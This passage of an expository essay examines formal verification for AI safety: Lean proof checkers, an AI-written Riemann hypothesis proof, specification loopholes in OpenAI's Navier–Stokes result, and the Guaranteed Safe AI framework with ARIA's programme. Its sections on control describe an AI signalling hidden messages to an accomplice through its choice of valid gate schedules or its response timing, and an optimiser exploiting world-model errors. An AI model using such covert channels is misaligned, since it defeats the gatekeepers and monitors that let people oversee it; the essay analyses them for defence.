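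Wheeler's method tests the compiler itself, so one successful test covers every program that this compiler translates. Con-ron does not show whether Lean's compiler is clean, and users have to run both checkers on every proof. It also protects only against problems in the compilers. If the consistency theorem is wrong, con-ron inherits the error, because Breitner proved that it follows the same algorithm. Aeneas must also be trusted, since an error in its translation would make the refinement proof about a different program. The compilers are not fully independent either, since Lean normally produces its final machine code with Clang, which uses the same code generator as the Rust compiler, LLVM.

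### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche is faster than the official kernel it backs up, whereas Abrahamsson's verified checker was slower than its unverified rivals. De Moura reported in October that con-leche checked all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 69% as many instructions as the official kernel. In the Arena's late November round, which converts instruction counts into standardised times, con-leche took 17.0 minutes, con-ron 9.55 minutes and the official kernel 33.7 minutes.

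Speed mattered when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, open since 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with real part 1/2. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read quickly. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had full confidence in it.

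They applied four tests that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, had set out the week before:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
- The library proves that statement and not a different one. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, compared the two.
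- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted the exported file, including the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) published a log of the checks he ran at MIT. The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes. Con-leche accepted its 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80 threads.

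The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had both declined the file because they did not support one of the types it used. Sutherland got his result from a newer development version of con-leche. Declining was correct, since a checker should not accept a file that uses something its proof does not cover. But users need to know which version they are running, because a consistency proof for one version does not automatically cover the next.

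Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so AI was involved in the checking too. He published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands so that anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory could repeat the con-leche check rather than rely on the agent's report.

The assumption about set theory is less of a worry for this theorem than for the twin prime conjecture. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain inequality about the sum of the divisors of n holds for every whole number n above 5,040. If the hypothesis were false, some n would violate the inequality, and Lean could refute the hypothesis by calculation, just as it could refute a false claim that a program never enters an unsafe state. So if Lean's logic is consistent, a valid Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis means the hypothesis is true,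 whether or not inaccessible cardinals exist.

### Lean4lean and later versions

Lean's developers are also changing the rules that a checker must implement. Arthur Adjedj is working on a plan to simplify Lean's logic and kernel. Breitner reviews the changes, makes the same ones in con-leche and repairs its proof, to make sure that they introduce no new flaws. This way of updating a verifier avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. No version of con-leche has to prove its own reasoning sound before the next one replaces it, because each version has a consistency proof that relies on an assumption about set theory.

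Lean4lean is still worth finishing because its program follows the official kernel very closely. That made it inherit the Collatz bug, but it also means a proof about lean4lean would be more informative about the kernel most people use. It is already a capable checker. In the Arena's late November round, it rejected all 97 invalid proofs and wrongly rejected only seven of the 150 valid ones. It also accepted all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof, although Sutherland had to raise its step limit for five of them.

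In October, de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to take a few more months, after which Lean would have three verified kernels. On 3 December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had yet published it.

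## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalisation: whether the checked statement is the intended one

Even a verified kernel guarantees only that a theorem follows from the axioms. The theorem may still not mean what people think it means. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with the Goldbach conjecture, one version of which is that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. In Lean, his altered version looks roughly like this:

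```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

The last condition resembles p + q = n but is weaker, because Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers and subtraction stops at zero. For example, (3 + 3) − 20 = 0. The condition holds whenever p + q is at most n, so p = q = 3 works for every n in the theorem. Karazoupis submitted this proof to six kernel checks, and all six correctly accepted it, because the statement is true as written, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, namely 6.

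A mistake can also make a statement too strong. On Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows the variables to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. People tend to discover such mistakes when their proofs fail. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are harder to notice because they make it easier to prove, and in a safety specification they are also the dangerous ones.

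The reasons for trusting Lean do not show that the checked statement is the intended one. Hales begins his account of Lean's reliability with Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it is not. Lean's type theory makes it a syntax error to write down such a set, and Werner's translations between type theory and set theory are further evidence that the rules are consistent. Types also catch some errors of meaning, such as adding a number to a theorem. But p + q = n and (p + q) − n = 0 are both well-formed statements about natural numbers, and type theory gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

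### Whether OpenAI proved the intended theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal AI system proved in September that such a flow can blow up if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof, and they finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

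OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes its main theorem in words: for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. A second theorem covers flows that repeat periodically in space. These match alternatives C and D in the official description of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problem. Even OpenAI's main critics accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*).

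The argument is over whether the official description states the right problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts were thinking of a fluid with no external force. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told him. Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force.

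Howlett writes that the model in a sense found a loophole. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI had assigned alternatives C and D to some of the agents. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach behind the proof, also thinks including a force makes sense, because all known fluids are subject to one.

This should worry anyone who expects a short specification to be safe because people can read it. Mathematicians had 26 years to study the official description, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, yet it allowed a solution that many of them do not regard as an answer to their question. A powerful search covers everything the wording permits, including cases that few readers had taken seriously.

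### Whether the Lean proof follows the written proof

Bastounis and colleagues raise a different objection: the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. The lemma concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a smooth periodic function of two variables and Nφ is the rate of change of φ in a fixed direction. It gives a solution φ and bounds its derivatives up to order m. The written bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, but the closest bound in Lean uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

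To see where the numbers come from, split F into waves of different frequencies k. Up to constant factors:

- Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies the size of each wave by at most |k|^m.
- Solving the equation multiplies it by at most |k|.
- If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4).

Multiplying these together gives |k|^−3, whose sum over all frequencies is finite in two dimensions, so the written bound is correct, although Lean did not check it. The Lean proof requires one more derivative and gets |k|^−4, whose sum is also finite, and the theorem needs only this weaker bound.

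Their other example comes from the part of the proof showing that two solutions must be the same. The written proof bounds an integral involving the pressure by using a published theorem about certain operators. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators, which requires an extra derivative, and gets a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare but don't claim that either is wrong.

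Such differences are to be expected because AI formalises a proof by revising Lean code, with the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't test whether the reasoning is still the same, and if the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for this argument in Lean and got a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, so Lean's acceptance of that proof is no evidence for the original argument.

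A computer has checked the Lean version, but the written proof has no such guarantee. Reed (2026), writing for the news site El-Balad, confuses matters by treating the changed bound as an error in the Lean version. Hansen told reporters, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong", and added that they were not saying it was correct either. Reed includes no reply from OpenAI. The repository's description of its contents as "formalizations of the results presented in" the papers is accurate for the main theorems but not for every lemma.

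A mismatch of this kind would not affect a safety gate, which relies on the formal proof, but it might mislead people who read the written safety argument. Suppose an engineer reads that argument to find out whether a plant can do without one of its sensors. If the formal proof uses the sensor and the written one doesn't, the engineer will draw the wrong conclusion even though the formal proof is valid.

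### The theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they summarise by saying that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their starting point is an imaginary textbook that takes a polynomial p with integer coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

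The remark is trivial if r exists, but r may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. Lean's library has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues call this a mistranslation because the text refers to a number that does not exist. They think a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate it.

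To decide when to refuse, the translator has to determine whether n exists. If k is at least 9, no algorithm can do this for every polynomial, even with an oracle that decides whether any given program halts. The proof uses the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that polynomial equations can encode the halting of programs. "The equation has no solution for some n" can therefore mean "this program runs forever on some input". One could use the oracle to test the inputs one by one, but if the program halts on all of them, the search never ends.

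More complicated definitions make the problem harder. Bastounis and colleagues measure difficulty by the Solvability Complexity Index, the number of successive limits needed to reach the answer. The halting problem has index 1 because one can run a program for t steps and answer "it never halts" unless it has halted by then. As t increases, the answer eventually becomes right and stays right, although nobody can tell in general when. The polynomial problem has index 2, and each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" in the definition adds 1. A translator that handles all such definitions has to solve problems of every finite index. "Harder than any computational problem" therefore means harder than any problem with a finite index.

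The theorem is correct, but its premises are very strong. For every text in an infinite family, the translator must give either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that there isn't one. It also may not translate the remark as "if n exists, then …", which a careful editor would probably suggest.

A programme in which people approve one short specification meets none of these conditions. When the translator can't find a proof that n exists, it can decline the text, though it will sometimes decline one it could have translated. It can also state that it is assuming n exists and let people decide whether to accept that. Like Rice's theorem about programs, the theorem rules out a method that works for every text, but it doesn't rule out translating a particular text.

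The empty-set example matters more in practice than the theorem. Suppose a specification requires a chemical plant to wait at least the shortest safe delay before opening a valve. If no delay is safe, the set of safe delays is empty, so the Lean function returns 0 and the plant can meet the specification by opening the valve immediately.

### Specifications that are too long to read

The first of Buzzard's tests for AI-written Lean code, which the Lean and Mathlib communities applied to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of the 290 results that came with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its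 Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

Other statements are short but depend on very long definitions. The Riemann hypothesis avoided this difficulty because experts had already examined its statement in Mathlib. Hales puts the number of definitions in Mathlib at over 100,000, but many are still missing. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, with about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions in an AI-generated library. These include the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

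Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are correct is that the theorem was proved. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would usually be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list covered every group, the theorem would be trivial.

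A safety specification for a power grid or a laboratory would probably have the same problem, since it would need many definitions that no library contains. If AI writes them and nobody can read them all, people can still partly check them.

Testing the example n = 20 is enough to expose the false Goldbach statement. For a safety specification, the most useful test examples are systems already known to be unsafe, because a specification that accepts one of them is too weak.

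One way to check a formal definition is to prove consequences it is expected to have. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so one should be able to prove this from a correct definition of the group. If the proof gives another number, the definition is wrong. AI can write such proofs and a kernel can check them, so people need to read only the consequences.

**Comparing independent formalisations.** Two teams can formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove that their versions agree. They have to compare the definitions and conditions, not just the finished theorems, because any two proved statements are trivially equivalent. For example, if the variables are natural numbers and subtraction stops at zero, the conditions p + q = n and (p + q) − n = 0 differ when p = q = 3 and n = 20, since only the second holds. If both teams misunderstand the requirement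 in the same way, their versions will agree but be wrong.

AI could also translate the specification back into English, but Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check that translation too. An AI that reads (p + q) − n = 0 as "p and q add up to n" would hide the mistake people were looking for.

AI reviewers have a poor record on at least one large project. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists the project among the milestones of automatic formalisation. But Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books and did not find a single accurate formalisation, although Meta had counted 56% of the book's target statements as formalised. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly by asking other AIs. Newer models may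 well do better, although a specification's author and its reviewer could still miss the same errors if they are copies of the same model.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that believing a result because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". He describes mathematics as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim. Someone who accepts a long specification because AI reviewers approved it also relies on authority, and with less reason, because there is no equivalent of Lean's proof-checking kernel for checking that a specification means what was intended.

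AI could be more useful for finding flaws in a specification than for confirming that it is right. People could ask it for a system that meets the specification but is unsafe, then judge the example themselves, which is much easier than reading thousands of lines of definitions. If the AI finds no such system, that is some evidence for the specification, provided that the AI really tried.

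## Guaranteed Safe AI: world models written by AI

Proving that an AI meets a specification that forbids physical harm requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. For an AI in charge of a dam, the model must connect the AI's commands to the height of the river before anyone can prove that it will never flood the town below. In guaranteed safe AI, the 2024 framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, AI may write much of the world model. Although a small program can check an AI-written proof without anyone having to trust the AI, no program can check whether an AI-written world model matches the world.

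### Levels of world model and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Several levels in this ranking use probabilistic causal models, which give the probability of each outcome of an action, such as opening a gate.

| Level | World model | What AI may write | Human audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | Not applicable | None |
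| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | All of it | None of its inner workings |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models | All of it | People test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models | Possibly all of them | Experts in the subject audit them fully |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Possibly all of them | The proof does much of the work, but people must accept the laws |
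| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world | Not applicable | None needed |

A language model that writes world models as programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. The test at level 2 is fairly weak because it can show that the system has neglected known science, but not whether the system's own additions are right. Level 5 avoids this problem by requiring guarantees to hold in every possible world, but few do. It can cover "the controller never sends a number above 100" but not "the river never floods the town." A designer can mix levels, for example by using stronger models for sensors than for people.

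The verifier has its own scale, from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are tests of increasing thoroughness. At levels 6 and 7 the testing would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 8 people also know how much remains uncovered when it stops. A level 9 verifier gives a limit that the probability of failure never exceeds. Level 9 includes formal proofs, which put the probability at zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 strong enough, and add in a footnote that a formal proof at level 9 need not be readable, because its checker is simple.

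If people can't read the world model, its errors can go unnoticed, because the proof assumes the model is correct and the checker only tests whether the conclusion follows from it. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, rejects fully automated modelling because it would expose people to the AI's mistakes or to deliberate deception. Ammann wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who would ideally be able to audit the whole model.

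### Why a proof cannot show that the model is right

A world model cannot prove its own accuracy, even when Gödel's theorems do not apply to it. Tarski showed that elementary Euclidean geometry is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement in its language. But it does not describe physical space exactly, because gravity curves space, which physicists had to establish by measurement. A model of the dam could likewise be complete and consistent and still have the wrong width for the river. Adding the axiom "this model is accurate" would not help, since a wrong model can include that axiom too.

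Level 4 narrows the gap by requiring a proof that every change the laws of physics allow corresponds to a change the model allows, so the model leaves out nothing that could happen. People must still trust the laws, which is reasonable because physicists have tested them very thoroughly under ordinary conditions. They must also trust that the dam matches its description. The main obstacle is that such proofs would take an enormous amount of computation.

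A model can be useful without being exact. Suppose the model of the dam specifies only that the inflow is between 0 and 500 cubic metres per second. If the AI's plan is safe for every inflow in that range, nobody has to predict the actual figure. Engineers call a model a sound over-approximation when it allows everything that can really happen, along with some things that can't. They still have to use flood records and weather science to determine whether the inflow could ever exceed 500.

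Some worry that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI needs reliable plans to be seriously dangerous, so if such an AI can exist, sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is not fully convincing, because a defender's model has to cover every plan that the verifier might approve, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works. Some disasters also require little prediction, since someone can break a dam without knowing which houses the water will reach.

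### How model error accumulates

Suppose that a proof shows the AI's policy to be safe for n steps in the model, and that at each step the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

At each step, if the model has been right at every earlier step, it is right with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these probabilities gives the bound. The proof applies for as long as the model stays right.

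With ε at one in a million, the bound is 0.99 after 10,000 steps but only about 0.37 after a million. An AI that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. After a year the bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. By then the proof no longer gives a useful bound on the risk, though an accident isn't necessarily likely, because many model errors do no harm.

The multiplication also requires the chance of an error at each step to stay below ε *given that the model has been right so far*. Suppose each step, taken on its own, has a one in a million chance of error, but exactly one error always occurs somewhere in the million steps. The chance of a run without errors is then zero, not 0.37.

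A small ε is also hard to establish by testing. To keep the bound at 0.99 over a million steps, ε has to be about one in 100 million. N steps without an error give 95% confidence that ε is below about 3/N, so the test would need about 300 million error-free steps, which would take nine and a half years at one step a second. Conditions would have to stay the same during the test and afterward. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that passes its tests, after which human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

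A capable AI can also make the errors more frequent. If it searches through millions of plans for the one with the best predicted result, it will tend to choose a plan whose result the world model overrates. An error rate measured on ordinary plans may therefore greatly understate the error rate on the plans the AI selects.

One remedy is to approve the AI for a limited time and require new verification before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but a thousand runs of a thousand steps still contain a million chances of error. The main benefit is what people learn between runs. A runtime monitor applies the same idea continuously by comparing observations with the model's predictions and handing control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor looks for signs that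 it is wrong. A commenter on Ammann's post overlooked this in calling monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". However, a monitor can't help when the first sign of an error is the harm itself, such as a flood.

### World models that contain the AI

A world model may have to describe the AI itself, its verifier, and people who react to the AI's predictions. This self-reference causes real problems for the framework.

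Suppose an AI forecasts whether a town's reservoir will run low this summer and publishes the answer. If it forecasts a shortage, people save water and the reservoir stays full. If it forecasts no shortage, they water their gardens and the reservoir runs low. Neither forecast can come true, however much the AI knows about the town.

The difficulty arises because people react abruptly. Suppose instead that the AI forecasts water use of x million litres a day, and people then use 120 − x/2. A forecast of 80 comes true, because 120 − 40 = 80. If people's response changes smoothly with the forecast and stays within fixed limits, there is always at least one forecast that comes true, whereas with a yes-or-no forecast it may be that neither answer does.

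The same thing happens when a program can consult a prediction of its own next action. It can simply do the opposite, like Turing's program D. Even a cooperative program has trouble predicting itself by simulation, because the simulation must contain another simulation, and so on without end. (Reflective oracles, an idealised construction, avoid the contradiction by answering at random in the awkward cases.)

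Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their world model can instead give a *set* of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every combination. For the reservoir, the model might give a range of 60 to 130 million litres of water use a day, whatever the forecast. If the plan is safe at 130, it is safe however people respond within that range, even if they deliberately defy the forecast.

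In the framework, this approach is meant for people and other very complex systems, but it also works for the AI, because the model can allow every output the AI is able to send. The valve controller's proof did this by covering every non-negative d without predicting which would arrive. However, fewer plans can be proved safe as the set of allowed behaviors grows. If the model allows people to do anything, including blowing up the dam, no plan for the dam can be proved safe. The proof may not apply to what people actually do if the set is too small.

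The verifier is harder to treat this way. Suppose a plan is to open the gate now and tomorrow do whatever the verifier approves. To prove the plan safe today, the verifier has to prove that whatever it approves tomorrow will be safe. If it approves whatever has a proof in its formal system T, it has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T cannot justify that inference in general.

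One design in Ammann's reply, the "black-box simplex" architecture, offers a solution. An advanced controller runs the system while a conservative controller stands by. Before each step, a check determines whether the conservative controller could still bring the system back to safety after that step. If not, the conservative controller takes over at once. The advanced controller can be an AI that nobody understands, because the proof holds whatever the AI does between checks.

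This avoids Löb's theorem if the check is a fixed calculation, such as how high the water could rise in two steps at the maximum inflow. Ordinary arithmetic can prove such a calculation correct. If the check instead accepts any proof in T that recovery is possible, the designers must again trust T, as they did with the operating system in the Tegmark–Omohundro plan.

### Hidden messages and human psychology

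Even a harmless plan can influence the people who read it. If 1,024 gate schedules all meet the specification, the AI can convey 10 bits of information through its choice of schedule. At one schedule a day, it can convey 1,000 bits in a hundred days, enough for a short message to an accomplice. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A weaker rule would limit how much information the choice can carry. Neither rule covers how long the AI takes to answer, which the designers would also need to hold constant.

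Requiring a unique answer suits problems with one best answer, but it suits conversation much less well. Ammann does not recommend guaranteed safe AI for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but also wants the method to cover AI systems that are dangerous because they can exploit human psychology. In another comment on the post, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and what share of valuable work the AI could still do if it were limited to tasks with provably unique answers. Neither question has a good answer yet. The method looks promising for a dam controller that outputs only a gate position, but much less promising for an AI that advises the dam's operators.

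### Bengio's bound over many world models

Choosing a single world model is risky when several fit the data. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the framework, proposed in 2024 that a "cautious scientist" AI should keep many and use them together to bound the chance of harm. Each theory T of how the world works starts with a weight. The AI multiplies the weight by the probability that T gave to the observed data D, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The new weights, P(T | D), are called the posterior. The probability that an action a causes harm is then the weighted average

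P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T),

where the sum runs over all the theories. A gatekeeper can refuse any action for which this exceeds a limit.

Suppose that the AI has three theories about an old dam:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that opening the gate causes harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam is sound | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The dam has small cracks | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
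| The foundation has shifted | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The average is about 0.0052, more than fifty times the figure from the most likely theory. Nearly all of it comes from the theory with a weight of 1%, so an AI that considered only the most likely theory would miss almost all of the risk.

The average also puts an upper bound on the true risk. If the true theory has weight w, it contributes w times the true probability of harm to the average, and the other contributions can't be negative. So the true probability of harm is at most the average divided by w. To keep that probability at or below 1 in 1,000 when w might be as low as 0.01, the gatekeeper has to refuse every action whose average is above 1 in 100,000.

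Nobody knows which theory is true, but the chance of its weight falling far is limited. If the true theory starts with weight π, the chance that its weight ever drops below δ × π is at most δ. With π and δ both at 0.01, the weight stays at or above 0.0001 with at least 99% probability. This guarantee is weak, because the true risk could still be 10,000 times the weighted average across theories.

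All this assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. If it is not, w is zero and the average gives no bound. The question of whether the model matches the world therefore remains, now as the question of whether the candidates include the true theory. The assumption is especially hard to satisfy when the world contains the AI, because an exactly true theory must then describe the computation that weighs the theories.

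Exact Bayesian inference is also usually infeasible to compute, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior, with an error that should shrink as training continues. But a network that has not yet found the shifted foundation would estimate the risk at about 0.0002 instead of 0.0052. Ammann accepts that, for this reason, such estimates are unreliable at any given moment, even if they would eventually be right.

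### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is one of the two most substantial critiques that Ammann's reply addresses. Dickson argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world will at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". For example, engineers verified software for the Perseverance lander, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the surface of Mars safely, or even that a defective transistor would not make the software fail.

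Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a simplified model can still be sound. Dickson also objects that a proof would need complete data about the initial state of the world. Ammann answers that a model with ranges does not need exact starting values. That is right, although someone still has to measure well enough to know that the true values are within the ranges.

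Dickson and Ammann disagree most sharply about DNA synthesis. Dickson expects nobody will soon be able to prove a synthesis machine safe, because predicting what a new virus does to people would take a simulation of the whole body. Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation, which would model whether any protein of the virus could pair with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus into the cell. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect people. Because the test is an over-approximation, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

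This is a good answer to the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough. But it gives a narrower guarantee than "this machine cannot make anything harmful", since a virus that destroys wheat would pass. It also requires accurate models of a vast number of protein pairs, and Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

Dickson also interprets advocates as promising "failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. This is a fair reading of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about what is provably impossible, but less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows a guarantee such as "at most a 1% chance that the temperature exceeds the limit". Even so, the most dangerous applications would need a bound close to zero, since a 1% chance of a DNA synthesis machine producing a pathogen would be unacceptable.

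Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would transform modelling and specification before AI itself became too dangerous. Ammann thought AI assistants for modelling would arrive soon. AI has since become extremely good at proofs, but there is much less evidence about how well it writes world models. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

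Dickson's last objection is that someone who receives a proof cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These would make it harder to substitute a different system, but the guarantee would then also depend on trusting the hardware and its manufacturer.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that the framework has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because people must now be convinced that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are correct.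 Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but only if people can understand them, so the audit at level 3 is especially important when AI writes the model.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has been trying to put the framework into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains while a "gatekeeper" let through only outputs with a mathematical safety guarantee. It hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. Nine British teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

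ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were likely to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress had disproved the assumption that dangerous models might not become openly available.

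Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised statement of the programme's aims, writing that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by protecting critical software from attack, rather than restricting what powerful AI may do.

ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. When Ammann invited applications, the plan was for teams to work in eight-week sprints, with independent attackers testing the results of each. In a letter, Ammann also suggested proof checkers as a target, shortly before Lean's kernel failed in July 2026. A further call, offering each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, had a deadline at the end of October,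 according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

The results ARIA describes for physical systems are still preparatory, and none involves an AI running a supply chain behind a gatekeeper. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and begun working with companies. The theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are meant to produce a common language for world models, specifications and proofs.

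The framework is easier to apply to cybersecurity than to physical systems such as rivers, because people designed the programming languages and processors that the world model has to describe. The change of direction means that the programme will produce less evidence on whether models of physical systems will work, which is what critics doubt most. It is not evidence that such models will fail, since ARIA had other reasons for the change.

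Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples in AI-written models. The approach is meant to avoid blind trust in the AI, but Ammann concedes that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

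## Self-modifying agents: trusting a successor that reasons the same way

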